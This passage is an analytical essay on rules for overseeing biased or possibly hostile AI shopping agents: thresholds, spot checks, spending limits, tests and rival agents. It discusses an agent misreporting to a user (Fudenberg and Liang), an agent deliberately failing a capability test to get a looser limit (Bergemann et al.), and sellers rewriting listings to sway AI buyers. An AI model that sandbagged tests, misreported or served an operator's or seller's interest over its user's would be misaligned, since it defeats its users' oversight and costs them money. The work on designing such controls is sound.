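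Their main rule works as follows.

1. The user announces a minimum for v minus the cost of the check.
2. The agent proposes one offer, or nothing.
3. The user checks the proposed offer, buys it if it meets the minimum, and otherwise buys nothing.

The agent gains nothing by lying, because the check would reveal it, and the user checks at most one offer. If we subtract each offer's checking cost from its value, the problem becomes the earlier one with a single agent and a flat threshold. The user can therefore secure half of the best offer's average value, after subtracting the checking cost.

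For example, suppose ten sellers each have a 10% chance of having a laptop worth $300 more to the firm than buying nothing, and otherwise have one worth the same to the firm as buying nothing. These are the firm's expected gains, calculated from those numbers.

| What the firm does | A check costs $20 | A check costs $300 |
|---|---|---|
| Checks the one laptop that the agent proposes | $182 | $0 |
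| Searches without the agent | $73 | $30 |
| Buys from one seller without checking | $30 | $30 |
| First-best | $195 | $195 |

In the $20 column, the agent searches and the firm pays for a single check. A firm without an agent would check up to nine sellers and, if they all failed, buy from the tenth unchecked. The $182 figure is correct only if an agent that finds nothing good says so. An AI agent might propose a bad offer instead, which would waste a check in 35% of searches and cost the firm an average of about $7 per search.

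The $300 column shows why no rule can guarantee the firm a fixed share of the first-best. A check would cost more than it could gain the firm, so the firm has to rely on the agent's word. An agent that always prefers the same seller will name that seller regardless of what the seller has in stock, and the firm gets $30, or 15% of the first-best. With 100 sellers and a 1% chance each, the firm would get $3 out of about $190.

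Hajiaghayi and colleagues therefore use a lower benchmark, the *attainable optimum*, which is the most that any non-random rule could secure against an agent whose preferences are the worst possible for the user. Let A be the highest average value of any single option, and let B be the average best value net of checking costs. They prove that the attainable optimum is at most A + B when using the agent is free. The user can get A by choosing the option with the highest average value without checking it, or at least B/2 by delegating and checking the proposal. The larger of these is always at least a third of A + B, and so at least a third of the attainable optimum. If every option costs the same to check, a different argument raises this guarantee to a half.

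The one-third figure is the worst case for a user who uses only one of the two methods instead of combining them. Suppose two sellers each have a 1% chance of an offer worth $10,000, which the user can check for free, and a third always has an offer worth $100, which costs $100 to check. The best plan is to check the first two and, if both fail, buy from the third without checking, which yields about $297 on average. A user who compares the $100 from the third seller with the $99.50 that delegation guarantees will buy from the third seller at once.

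A fee for using the agent lowers the guarantee. The guarantee falls from a third to a quarter if the fee is a quarter of B, and to a seventh if the fee is 40% of B. If the fee is so high that B minus the fee is no more than the user could get alone, the user can secure about half by ignoring the agent. Hajiaghayi and colleagues leave the range in between as an open problem. In the $20 example, that range runs from about $91 to $109, far above what a shopping agent is likely to charge for one laptop.

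### Spot checks

The user may not need to check every proposal. Hajiaghayi and colleagues consider only rules that don't randomise, but the original laptop example shows how random checks could help. In that example, A gives the firm 10 and the agent 9, while B, which exists with probability 0.7, gives the firm 100 and the agent 7. Suppose now that the firm can't tell A from B without a check.

The firm announces that it will check one proposal in four and refuse any that turns out to be A. An agent with both offers expects 0.75 × 9 = 6.75 from passing A off as B, and 7 from proposing B, so it proposes B. When only A exists, the agent proposes A and the firm buys it three times in four. The firm therefore expects 70 + 0.3 × 0.75 × 10 = 72.25, minus a quarter of the cost of a check. If it checked every proposal and always refused A, it would expect 70 minus 0.7 of that cost.

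This works well because A is worth having when there's nothing better. If A were a bad buy worth −100, the spot checks would yield only 47.50 before costs. The firm should then check every proposal unless a check costs more than 50.

### Accepting an offer some of the time

A user who can see what every proposed offer is worth can also gain from a random rule, as in the earlier variant of the laptop example. In an example from Armstrong and Vickers, the agent always has two offers. Each is equally likely to be a good type, worth 1 to the user and 0.5 to the agent, or a poor type, worth 0.1 to the user and 0.9 to the agent.

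| Rule for the poor type | User's expected gain |
|---|---|
| Always accept | 0.325 |
| Never accept | 0.75 |
| Accept half the time | 0.7625 |
| First-best | 0.775 |

If the user bans the poor type, the agent proposes a good offer whenever it has one, which is three times in four. If the user instead accepts the poor type half the time, the agent expects 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 from proposing it. A good offer gives the agent 0.5, so it still proposes one when it can. When it has only poor offers, the user now gets 0.1 half the time, which adds 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.0125 to the user's expected payoff. The user could accept the poor type up to five times in nine before the agent changed its behaviour.

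A refusal has to be final, because an agent that can come back with its other offer loses nothing by trying a poor one first. In this example the user's gain would then drop to about 0.54 (arithmetic), well below the gain from a plain ban. Armstrong and Vickers show more generally that random rules never help when the agent keeps its other offers after a refusal. An AI agent can usually come back with almost no effort, so the user would have to end the purchase after one refusal.

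The user will also find it hard to commit to the draw. As with a ban, they will want to relent after a refusal, and if nobody else saw the draw, they can claim that it allowed the offer. An agent that expects this will always propose the poor type when it has one, and the user's gain falls to 0.325.

Guo and Shmaya are more hopeful, because outsiders can compare a firm's past decisions with its announced odds, even if those decisions involved other agents and other kinds of project. They also argue that a firm can produce such odds without drawing lots. In an example from a 1986 survey of manufacturers, an employee sees several ways to save energy and may propose only one. A medium-sized project needs enthusiastic support from three levels of management, which is hard to get for a project that only cuts costs, so he proposes a small one.

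Purchasing software could make the draw instead, but the agent mustn't learn the result before it proposes. If the agent knew the poor type would pass this time, it would propose it. The software therefore can't make the draw first and write the result into a payment mandate that the agent can read.

### Why a request for three offers fails

Asking for several offers and taking the best works perfectly if the user knows exactly how many offers the agent has. Armstrong and Vickers note that if the agent has two, the user can insist on seeing both and choose between them. But the user usually doesn't know the number, and the agent usually has more offers than the user asks for.

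Suppose the agent holds ten offers, each with a value v to the user that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the agent's own ranking of them is unrelated to v. The user asks for three offers and buys the best. The agent can get the user to buy any offer except the two worst for the user by presenting it alongside those two. It will choose its favorite of the other eight, which amounts to a random pick for the user, worth 0.59 on average (arithmetic).

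| What the user asks for | Expected gain |
|---|---|
| One offer, with no minimum | 0.50 |
| The best of three | 0.59 |
| The best of five | 0.68 |
| One offer worth at least 0.725 | 0.83 |
| The best of nine | 0.86 |
| All ten | 0.91 |

A list does better than a simple minimum only if it shows the user at least nine of the ten offers. If the agent can also add worthless decoys, a list of any length yields only 0.50.

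### A shortlist that rewards good companions

Asking the agent for three offers fails because, if the agent lists another good offer beside its favourite, the user may choose that one instead. Guo and Shmaya design a rule that avoids this problem for a user who doesn't know which offers are likely to exist.

They measure a rule by its *worst-case regret*, the largest possible gap between the value of the best offer the agent holds and the value the user expects to get. The user averages over their own random draws but assumes nothing about the offers. The most valuable offer possible is worth 1 to the user, the largest commission is 1, and every offer is worth at least as much as not buying. The user can see both v and u for every proposed offer.

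If the agent may propose only one offer, no yes-or-no rule can bring worst-case regret below 0.5. Consider an offer that is worth 0.5 to the user and pays the agent the maximum. If the user accepts such an offer, the agent will propose it even when another available offer is worth 1 to the user, so the regret is 0.5. If the user refuses it, the regret is also 0.5 when the agent has no other offer.

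Random acceptance helps if every offer pays the agent at least some amount m. The best rule is to accept any offer worth at least 1/(2 − m) to the user and to accept a lesser offer with probability m/u, where u is the agent's commission on that offer. A lesser offer then earns the agent m on average, whatever its commission, so the agent has no reason to propose one in place of an offer the user would accept outright. Worst-case regret falls to (1 − m)/(2 − m). If the smallest commission is half the largest (m = 0.5), the regret is 0.33 instead of 0.5. If some offers pay the agent nothing, m is zero and random acceptance alone doesn't help.

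When the agent may propose several offers, the user accepts an offer proposed alone with some probability and uses three steps to set the odds for a list.

1. Work out what the agent would expect to earn from proposing each listed offer alone.
2. Promise the agent the largest of these amounts.
3. Among all the ways to pick from the list at random that keep this promise, choose the one that is best for the user.

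When m is zero, the user always accepts a single offer if its value v is at least 0.75, and otherwise accepts it with probability 0.25/(1 − v). Suppose laptop X is worth $50 to the firm and pays the agent 0.9, while laptop Y is worth $100 and pays the agent 0.3. If $100 counts as 1, the firm would accept X alone half the time, giving the agent an expected 0.45. It would always accept Y alone, giving the agent 0.3. The firm therefore promises the agent an expected 0.45 for listing both. It does this by buying Y with probability 0.75 and X with probability 0.25, since 0.75 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.45.

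The agent loses nothing by adding Y to the list, and the firm expects to get $87.50. Under the best rule for single proposals, the agent would propose X and the firm would get $50. Asking for a list is worse for the firm when X is the only laptop, because the firm then buys X only half the time and expects to get $25.

Worst-case regret falls from 0.5 to 0.25. This improvement requires both the list and the random draw, since neither helps by itself when m is zero. A list of two offers is enough to reach 0.25 if it contains the offer the agent would most like to propose on its own and the offer the user likes best.

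The rule is hard to apply. The firm has to know what every seller pays the agent, and Guo and Shmaya leave the case of hidden commissions to future work. The firm also has to buy X one time in four even though Y, worth twice as much, is on the same list, and a purchasing manager would find that choice hard to explain. Guo and Shmaya show that if the firm can commit to buying nothing but not to taking the worse of two listed offers, it can do no better with a list than with single proposals.

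### Rival agents

A user can also get a second offer from a second agent. *Delegating to Multiple Agents* (Hajiaghayi, Rezaei and Shin, 2023) models several agents, each of which has its own offers and gains only if the user buys the one it proposed. The paper shows that the user needs no procedure more elaborate than taking one proposal from each agent, dropping any outside a permitted set, and buying the best of the rest.

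Suppose first that each agent can see what the others have found. If agents are ranked by their most valuable offer, the user gets at least the value of the second-ranked agent's best offer. For example, agent 1 has laptops worth $100, $85 and $40 to the firm, and likes the $40 one most and the $100 one least. Agent 2's best laptop is worth $80. If agent 1 proposes its favourite, agent 2 can beat it, so agent 1 proposes the $85 laptop.

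This works even if the user knows nothing about the distribution of offers. No rule for a single agent gives a comparable guarantee without that knowledge. If two agents each hold ten offers with values spread evenly between 0 and 1, the user gets at least 0.87 on average, against a first-best of 0.95. With three agents, the user gets at least 0.92, against 0.97 (arithmetic). With a single agent whose ranking is unrelated to v, the best flat threshold yields 0.83, and the user has to know the distribution to set it.

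Hajiaghayi and colleagues attach several conditions to this result.

- *The user must break ties by a fixed rule.* Suppose two agents each have a laptop worth $20 to the firm that pays the agent 10, and one worth $80 that pays 4. If the firm tosses a coin when proposals are equal, both agents can safely propose the $20 laptop, because half a chance of 10 is better than a certain 4. If agent 1 wins all ties, agent 2 gets nothing unless it proposes the $80 laptop, and agent 1 then has to match it.
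- *The agents must be about equally good.* If agent 2 has nothing worth more than $5, agent 1 can win with a laptop worth $6. A user who knows the distribution can still set a minimum and secure half of the first-best, but that is no better than the guarantee with one agent.
- *The agents must be able to see each other's offers.* If they know only what their rivals are likely to have, each may prefer a small chance of a large commission to a better chance of a small one.

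The last condition can matter a great deal. Hajiaghayi and colleagues show that if commissions fall steeply enough as v rises, there is an equilibrium in which every agent proposes the offer worst for the user. With two agents and ten offers each, the user in that equilibrium gets 0.13 instead of 0.87 (arithmetic).

They have a more positive result for hidden offers when u and v are unrelated and both spread evenly between 0 and 1. If every agent proposes the user's favourite, no agent can gain more than 0.39 by switching when there are many agents, or 0.86 when there are two, on a scale where the largest possible gain is 1. The bound for two agents is too weak to tell us much about what they would do.

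A user who knows the distribution can do better. Hajiaghayi and Shin report that Bechtel and Dughmi proved in *Efficient Multi-Agent Delegated Search* (2025) that the user's share of the first-best approaches 100% as the number of agents grows, even if the agents can't see each other's offers. The agents must still be symmetric, but a single agent's offers can come from different distributions.

### Agents that share a bias

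Two AI agents built on the same model may favour the same sellers. In theory this does no harm if they compete, because the argument that the user gets at least the second-best agent's offer doesn't depend on how the agents rank the offers. If both agents search the same public listings, each can propose the best laptop on sale, so the user should get it even if both would rather sell something else.

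That conclusion holds only if each agent tries to get its own proposal chosen. Two agents from the same operator probably don't, since the operator collects the commission whichever proposal the user buys. The operator does best if both propose the seller that pays the highest commission. Agents from different operators have more reason to compete, but an agent that proposes the first acceptable offer won't respond to a rival either.

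A second agent can still help without competing, because the user gets to choose between two proposals. How much it helps depends on whether the agents make the same choices. In the next table, each agent again has ten offers with values between 0 and 1 and a ranking unrelated to v, and neither agent responds to the other (arithmetic).

| Second agent | No minimum | Minimum of 0.725 |
|---|---|---|
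| None | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| Same offers, same ranking | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| Same offers, unrelated ranking | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Ten different offers | 0.67 | 0.90 |

If both agents rank the same offers identically, the second adds nothing. A second agent with an unrelated ranking helps a good deal if the user accepts anything, but adds only 0.02 if the user already has a good minimum. A second agent that searches different offers helps more, and the last row holds even if both agents have the same bias, because they apply it to different offers. For a firm with two agents, sending them to different sellers therefore matters more than choosing different models.

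The shopping experiments suggest that models from different developers share some biases, such as preferring the first proposal or the top row of a page, but differ in others, such as which column they favour. The five models in the ebook experiment didn't differ significantly in how well they promoted books when told to, so an operator's instruction could easily outweigh any differences between them.

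These are averages for each model, so they don't measure how often two models pick the same offer from the same page. They do allow a rough comparison. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the Fitbit from eight watches 45% of the time, and GPT-4.1 chose it about 25% of the time. If each run chose independently at those rates, two runs of Claude would both choose the Fitbit 20% of the time, and a run of Claude and a run of GPT-4.1 would both choose it 11% of the time. Two agents with no preference among the watches would both choose it less than 2% of the time. Mixing models therefore reduces the overlap here, but much of it remains.

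A shared preference for the top row is a particular concern because sellers can often pay for that position. Using an agent from a second developer wouldn't remove this preference. A user who controls how the results reach the agents can shuffle the results separately for each agent, so that the same bias leads to different offers. This would work even with two runs of the same model, although both would still favor the Fitbit.

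## When the agent's bias is unknown or sellers adapt to the rule

Most of the rules described so far assume that the user knows roughly what the agent favours, and that sellers make the same offers whatever rule the user sets. Either assumption can fail, because an operator can change an agent's ranking overnight, and a seller who learns a firm's price cap has a reason to charge exactly that much.

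### An agent that may be friendly or hostile

*Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) studies an AI that either shares its user's aims or wants to do as much harm as it can. The user can't tell which, so the only safeguard is to limit what the AI knows. The paper's example is a doctor deciding whom to treat, but the model also fits a firm that buys refurbished laptops.

Suppose a quarter of the laptops on offer are good and worth $100 more than their price, and the rest are bad and worth $100 less. The firm knows these shares from past purchases but can't tell the laptops apart. It lets the agent split them into two groups using one feature of the listings, such as the seller's returns policy. The agent reports what share of each group is good, and the firm buys every laptop in any group reported to be at least half good. The firm rejects any report that doesn't imply that a quarter of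 all the laptops are good.

If the feature marks out 10% of the laptops, a friendly agent may discover that they are all good. The firm then gains $10 per laptop considered. In the worst case, they are all bad, a hostile agent reports that they are good, and the firm loses $10 per laptop considered. The agent can't trick the firm into buying the other 90%, because at least 45% of all laptops would then have to be good, and the firm knows that only 25% are. A feature that marks out 25% of the laptops raises both the possible gain and loss to $25.

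So the firm can control how many purchases the agent influences, but not whether it improves them. Fudenberg and Liang prove that if, in every group the user can already distinguish, fewer than a third or more than two thirds of the items are good, each extra dollar of gain in the best case adds a dollar of loss in the worst case. A user who gives more weight to the worst case should therefore tell the AI nothing, while one who gives more weight to the best case should provide a feature that could let a friendly AI sort the items perfectly.

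The trade-off is worse when the shares of good and bad laptops are closer to even. Suppose 40% of the laptops are good and the feature marks exactly those. A hostile agent can report that none of the marked laptops are good and that two thirds of the unmarked ones are. This adds up to the correct 40%, so the firm buys the unmarked 60%, which are all bad. A feature that marks just under 20% of the laptops prevents this, because the agent again can't make a believable case for the larger group. The last column of the table follows from their theorem.

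| What the agent may use | Best case, per laptop considered | Worst case | Right choice if the weight on the worst case is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | $0 | Above 1/2 |
| A feature marking just under 20% | $20 | −$20 | Between 1/3 and 1/2 |
| A feature marking 40% | $40 | −$60 | Below 1/3 |

The weight can represent the probability that the AI is hostile, though the best case also requires a feature that happens to separate good laptops from bad ones. These results are proofs, not simulations, and they assume that the user knows the true shares and can find a feature that picks out any share they like.

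An unknown bias does much less harm if the user can measure v, the gain from a proposed offer. In the earlier example with ten offers worth between 0 and 1, a flat threshold of 0.77 yields 0.82 on average if the agent's ranking is unrelated to v, and 0.78 if the agent always proposes the worst acceptable offer. Each figure is within 0.01 of what the best flat threshold for that agent would yield. The agent could do more harm by returning no offer, but the user would then be no worse off than without an agent. Limiting the agent's influence therefore matters most for purchases the user can't check.

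### One spending limit for an agent of unknown bias

A spending limit is often the only rule that a payment system can enforce. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) derives the best limit for an agent that knows the right action but prefers to go beyond it. As in Holmstrom's model, every action is feasible and the user doesn't know which is right.

Suppose the right amount to spend on a job is equally likely to be anywhere from $1,000 to $2,000. The agent knows the right amount but would spend $200 more, and the user's loss grows with the square of the error. The user's best spending limit is $1,800. With that limit, the agent spends $1,800 whenever the right amount is above $1,600, and $1,800 is the midpoint of the range from $1,600 to $2,000.

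In this example, the best limit is the top of the range minus the bias. If the user doesn't know the bias, they should instead subtract the square root of the average squared bias. For an agent equally likely to overspend by $100 or $300, this is about $224, so the limit should be $1,776. That is stricter than the $1,800 limit for a known bias of $200, because large errors do disproportionately more harm.

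Bergemann and colleagues prove that the user gains nothing by letting the agent choose from a menu of limits or other permitted sets, as long as the possible biases aren't too large (here, no more than $776). The user wants a stricter limit for a more biased agent, but the more biased agent would pick the looser limit from a menu.

### When a limit should depend on a test

A user might test the agent first and set the limit based on its score. In this part of the model, capability means the largest action the agent can carry out. An agent can score below its capability on the test, but not above it.

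Whether testing helps depends on how bias changes with capability. Suppose a weaker agent would overspend by $300 and a stronger one by $100. The user should set a limit of $1,700 for the weaker agent and $1,900 for the stronger one. The stronger agent then has no reason to fail the test deliberately, because failing would give it the lower limit. Bergemann and colleagues prove that when bias falls with capability, the user does as well as if they knew the agent's type.

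Now suppose the stronger agent is the one that overspends by $300. The user wants to limit it to $1,700 and give the weaker agent $1,900, but the stronger agent can fail the test on purpose and get $1,900 too. Testing is then provably no better than setting one limit for everyone, which is again $1,776 if the two types are equally likely.

The paper is a preliminary draft, and its results on testing cover only upper limits. Other permitted sets can sometimes do slightly better, although upper limits come close to the best in the paper's simulations.

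It isn't clear which case describes shopping agents. In ACES, the mock-shop experiment, newer models made fewer mistakes. When one of several identical products was 1% cheaper, Claude Sonnet 3.5 chose a more expensive one over 63% of the time, compared with about 9% for GPT-4.1. But a more capable model may also be better at following an operator's instruction to favour a seller, and a test of competence wouldn't reveal that instruction.

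### When a limit gives users a reason to exaggerate

The user may describe a purchase to the agent while an employer or the agent's operator sets its limits. Dube (2026), in *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?*, asks when such a user does best by describing their wishes honestly.

Suppose a department asks its company's agent to bid for a used server in an auction where the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid. The server is worth $1,000 to the department, and the only rival's bid is equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $1,000. The best bid is $500, which wins half the time and yields an average gain of $250.

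The company now forbids the agent to bid more than 40% of the value the department states. If the department honestly says $1,000, the agent bids $400, and the department expects 0.4 × $600 = $240. If it says $1,250, the agent bids $500 and the department expects $250. Exaggerating by a quarter cancels the rule. (The 40% rule is Dube's example, and the dollar amounts are arithmetic.)

With a fixed limit of $400, by contrast, no description can get the agent to bid more, so the department gains nothing by exaggerating, but it still loses $10 compared with having no limit. A limit that removes the best action whatever the user says need not encourage lying. Users are tempted to lie when the limit blocks the best action if they are honest but allows it if they give a different description.

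Dube proves a general version of this result. The most a user can gain by misdescribing their wishes is the difference in value to them between the best action that any description would produce and the action that the honest description produces. So if a limit moves an honest user away from the best action but leaves that action available through another description, the user gains by giving a dishonest one.

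One solution is to have the agent choose the *allowed* action that best fits the user's stated preferences, instead of restricting its choice afterwards. The user then does best by being honest if the agent is loyal, but may still gain by exaggerating if the agent is biased. In the original laptop example, a firm that would be happy with a laptop worth 10 does better by telling the agent that it needs one worth at least 50. Announcing a threshold and keeping to it has the same effect without misleading anyone.

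Dube also ran a simulated auction with 25 language models from five providers. A cap left the first 40 units of each bid unchanged and reduced the rest to 40% of its size. With every model, a user would have gained by overstating the value, on average by a factor of between 1.2 and 1.8. Dube imposed the cap and calculated the gains from the models' bids, so the test doesn't show whether real users would find the right amount to exaggerate or whether models' own safety training gives users the same reason to do so.

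In a second test with five of the models, Dube offered a menu of allowed bids instead of cutting the bid afterwards. Given an honest description, four models chose the best bid. The fifth, GPT-4o, bid too much, so letting a model choose within the limit helps only if it chooses well.

### A seller who knows the cap

Suppose a monitor is worth $120 to a firm and costs its only seller $60 to supply. The firm has a price cap of $100. If the seller knows the cap, it charges $100 and makes $40, and the firm gains $20. The next table shows, by arithmetic, how the price changes with what the seller knows and whom it competes with.

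| Situation | Price | Seller's profit | Firm's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone seller knows the cap is $100 | $100 | $40 | $20 |
| Lone seller knows the cap is $80 | $80 | $20 | $40 |
| Lone seller thinks the cap is equally likely to be anywhere from $60 to $120, and it is $100 | $90 | $30 | $30 |
| A rival's cost is $70, and the agent buys the cheapest | Just under $70 | About $10 | About $50 |
| A rival's cost is $70, but the agent always prefers the first seller, who knows the cap is $100 | $100 | $40 | $20 |

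In the third row, the seller weighs a higher price against the risk of losing the sale. Its expected profit is (P − 60) × (120 − P)/60, which is highest at P = $90. Secrecy saves this firm $10, but a firm with a secret cap of $85 would not get a monitor, even though both sides would have been happy to trade at $80.

Sellers can also learn a secret price limit from refusals. A seller that can try again without penalty can start at $120 and lower its price a dollar at a time until the payment goes through at $100. The firm can prevent this by limiting the number of attempts or by making a seller's first price final.

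If a lone seller will learn the cap anyway, the firm should set a low one and announce it. If the firm knew that the monitor costs $60 to supply and could really walk away from any price above $61, it could set a cap of $61 and buy the monitor at that price. If it knows only that the cost is equally likely to be anywhere from $40 to $120, a cap of $120 gains it nothing, because the seller always charges $120. A cap of $100 gains 0.75 × $20 = $15 on average, and the best cap, $80, gains 0.5 × $40 = $20.

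The same logic applies to any minimum standard. If every seller knows the threshold and faces no competition, every accepted offer will be worth exactly the threshold to the user. Accepting any offer with v above zero then gives the user almost nothing. In the earlier uniform example, where sellers didn't adapt, purchases under that rule averaged 0.5.

Competition works better than secrecy here, but only if the agent responds to price. An agent that favours a seller for reasons other than price lets that seller charge up to the cap, as in the last row. The cap matters most in this case because nothing else limits the price.

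### What a shopping agent gives away

An agent has to know the rule to follow it, and sellers may learn whatever the agent knows. In *When Agents Shop for You*, Alavi and Nozari (2026) tested how much a buyer's agent reveals while shopping for headphones. The agent talked to a seller's agent for up to four turns, and then a separate AI read the conversation and estimated the most the buyer would pay.

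Some of the buyer's agents received only a description of the customer, such as a graduate student on a tight budget or a serious audiophile. The researchers had privately assigned each description a maximum price between $50 and $500. Other agents received one of these amounts as an explicit budget, with strict instructions to keep it confidential. The experiment covered 720 conversations.

| What the agent had | Rise in the estimate when the true maximum rises by $100 | Average error |
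|---|---|---|
| A description of the customer | $100 | $48 |
| A confidential budget | $21 | $92 |

Although the descriptions contained no price, they revealed much more than the confidential budgets did. Alavi and Nozari suggest that an agent given a description of a customer shops as that customer would. The student's agent focused on a $40 difference in price, while the audiophile's agent asked about lossless sound. When the researchers removed from the conversations everything that identified the customer, the estimates still rose by $93 for every $100.

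The size of this effect may not carry over to real shoppers. Claude Haiku 4.5 played every role, so the same model produced and interpreted the behavior, and the maximum prices belonged to fictional customers. The seller's prices were fixed apart from a discount of up to 10%, so the experiment measured how much information leaked but did not measure how much more customers paid because of it.

Still, a user who describes themselves in detail to get better recommendations may also help sellers charge them more. A cap limits the harm if the user keeps to it. A seller who works out that the monitor is worth $120 to the firm still can't charge more than $100. If the user sets the cap in the payment system without telling the agent, the agent can't reveal it but might waste its search on offers that the system will refuse.

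### Sellers who rewrite their listings

A seller can also adapt by making the agent more likely to choose its product. Allouah and colleagues tested this in ACES. They recorded how often an AI buyer chose each of eight products over 200 trials. They then randomly picked one product that had some sales and gave a second model, such as GPT-4.1, the page and the products' market shares. The second model rewrote the product's description to appeal to the buyer, with instructions not to invent features. The researchers repeated the 200 trials with the same shuffled positions, so any change beyond chance came from the new description.

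| AI buyer | Average gain in market share | Largest gain reported |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.7 points | 15.4 points (toilet paper) |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.6 points | 21.8 points (mousepad) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.8 points | 23.6 points (iPhone cover) |

The results varied a lot around these averages. In 75% of the combinations of product category and buyer, the change wasn't statistically significant. Each test also involved only one rewrite by one seller. Some of the gains might cancel out if every seller did the same, but they might grow if sellers rewrote repeatedly.

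The new description raised u, the agent's gain from the product, without changing the product or its price. A seller could then raise the price. Based on the researchers' estimates of how GPT-4.1 responds to price, we calculate that a product that rose from 10% to 15.6% of sales could cost about 37% more before its share fell back to 10%. A user who measures v from the price and specifications would notice that increase, and a flat threshold would limit it. A threshold based on last month's estimate of u might not limit it, because the new description has made that estimate out of date.

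### When sellers choose the commission

So far, each offer has come with a fixed commission. In practice, a seller may choose how much to pay the agent's operator, and will take the user's rule into account when choosing.

Let S be the total gain available from a sale, which is what the item is worth to the user minus what it costs the seller. This total is split three ways. The user gets v, the agent's operator gets the commission u, and the seller keeps

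S − v − u.

Under a threshold rule r(u), a seller who pays the agent a commission u must offer the user a value v of at least r(u). If the agent ranks offers only by commission, the seller has no reason to offer the user more, so v = r(u). If r rises with u, a seller who pays the agent more must also give the user more, so each extra dollar of commission costs the seller that dollar plus the increase in the threshold. Under a flat threshold, it costs only the dollar.

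Suppose one seller has $200 to divide and another has $140. They compete by raising their commissions until the seller with $140 can't go any higher.

| Rule | Winning commission | User's gain | Winning seller's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat: v at least $20 | $120 | $20 | $60 |
| Rising: v at least $20 + u | $60 | $80 | $60 |

Under the flat rule, the weaker seller can pay up to $140 − $20 = $120 in commission, and the stronger one wins by paying slightly more. Under the rising rule, the weaker seller must give the user a dollar for every dollar of commission it pays the agent, so it can pay at most $60 in commission. The same seller wins with the same profit under both rules, but the rising rule moves $60 from the operator to the user.

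A flat threshold of $80 would also give the user $80 here, but the rising rule has the advantage of adjusting to the market. If the sellers had only $60 and $50 to divide, the flat threshold would rule out both, while the rising rule would give the user $35. If they had $400 and $340, the flat threshold would still give the user $80, while the rising rule would give $180. A user who gets the commissions back through a lower fee has no reason to prefer either rule in the first example, since v + u is $140 both times.

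For this to work, the user has to observe v and every payment that could influence the agent. If sellers can hide their commissions, they will all declare zero, and the rising rule will require only $20 from them. The user would then do better with a flat threshold of $80.

Besides paying commissions on individual sales, a seller could also bias the agent by paying its operator a yearly fee, buying advertising from the operator or offering it a bonus for high volume. A large corporate customer might negotiate the right to audit such payments, but an ordinary shopper would have to trust what the operator said about them.

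### Lessons from commissions to human advisers

Economists have studied the same kind of competition among firms that pay financial advisers and doctors for referrals. In *Competition through Commissions and Kickbacks*, Inderst and Ottaviani (2012) model firms that compete for an adviser's recommendation through hidden kickbacks or disclosed commissions. They find that commissions make the adviser respond to conditions on the sellers' side of the market, and that requiring disclosure or capping commissions can do unintended harm.

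The two sellers above show how commissions can be useful. The seller with $200 to divide can outbid the one with $140, so the agent picks the sale that creates more total value. If the user banned commissions and the agent chose at random between the two, the average total value would fall to $170.

The user wouldn't bear that loss, because under the flat threshold they get $20 with or without commissions. The ban costs the operator its $120, while the sellers together keep $90 more on average because they no longer pay commissions. So even if commissions increase total welfare, that gives a user who cares only about v no reason to welcome them. A rising threshold avoids the choice between a ban and free competition, because the stronger seller still wins but must share more of its advantage with the user.

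The comparison with advisers is also loose because Inderst and Ottaviani's customers depend on the adviser to tell them which product suits them, whereas a threshold works only if the user can judge the proposed offer. According to Kellogg Insight's *Commissions, Kickbacks, and Consumers*, Inderst and Ottaviani's case against disclosure applies to brokers who care about their customers or their future business, and disclosure is good policy when a broker's reputation doesn't matter. An AI agent's operator also wants repeat business, but concern for its reputation restrains it only if users can tell when they've had a bad deal.

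### Does a language model maximise anything?

Much of this theory assumes that the agent proposes the permitted offer with the highest u, but a language model may have no stable u to maximise. Its choice can change with the order of products on the page, which other products are listed, or the wording of the request. Allouah and colleagues found that when Google replaced the preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's purchases shifted substantially from some products to others, although the products hadn't changed.

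Bergemann and colleagues reply that a preference can be just a way to describe consistent behaviour. If an agent's choices are coherent enough, they look as if the agent were maximising something, whatever happens inside the model. Bergemann and colleagues expect commercial pressure to make AI systems more coherent. That prediction may turn out to be true, but it doesn't help a user whose agent chooses differently from one day to the next.

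A flat threshold doesn't depend on u, so a user who doesn't know the agent's bias can still set one. It guarantees half of the first-best whether the agent chooses among the acceptable offers by commission, by position or at random. If the agent fails to propose an acceptable offer in a tenth of the searches that find one, and those failures are unrelated to the offers' values, the guarantee falls from 50% to 45%.

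Some of the other results also hold when the agent has no stable preference. In Fudenberg and Liang's model, the worst case covers every report that fits the known shares, so a confused AI can do no more harm than a hostile one. Dube's result on honesty assumes only that the agent responds to each description in a fixed way.

The more elaborate rules are less robust. For example, accepting offer A half the time works only if the agent takes the chance of refusal into account, and a model that doesn't may propose A anyway. The rule on commissions is an intermediate case, because the operator is a company that presumably wants more revenue. It can pursue that revenue by reordering the search results or changing the model's instructions, even if the model itself isn't motivated by money.

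A flat threshold still fails if the agent ignores it. If a firm requires at least 50 and the agent keeps proposing A, the firm ends up with nothing, even when B is available. The firm can test for this by giving the agent ten listings, only one of which meets the threshold, shuffling them between trials, and counting how often the agent proposes the right one.
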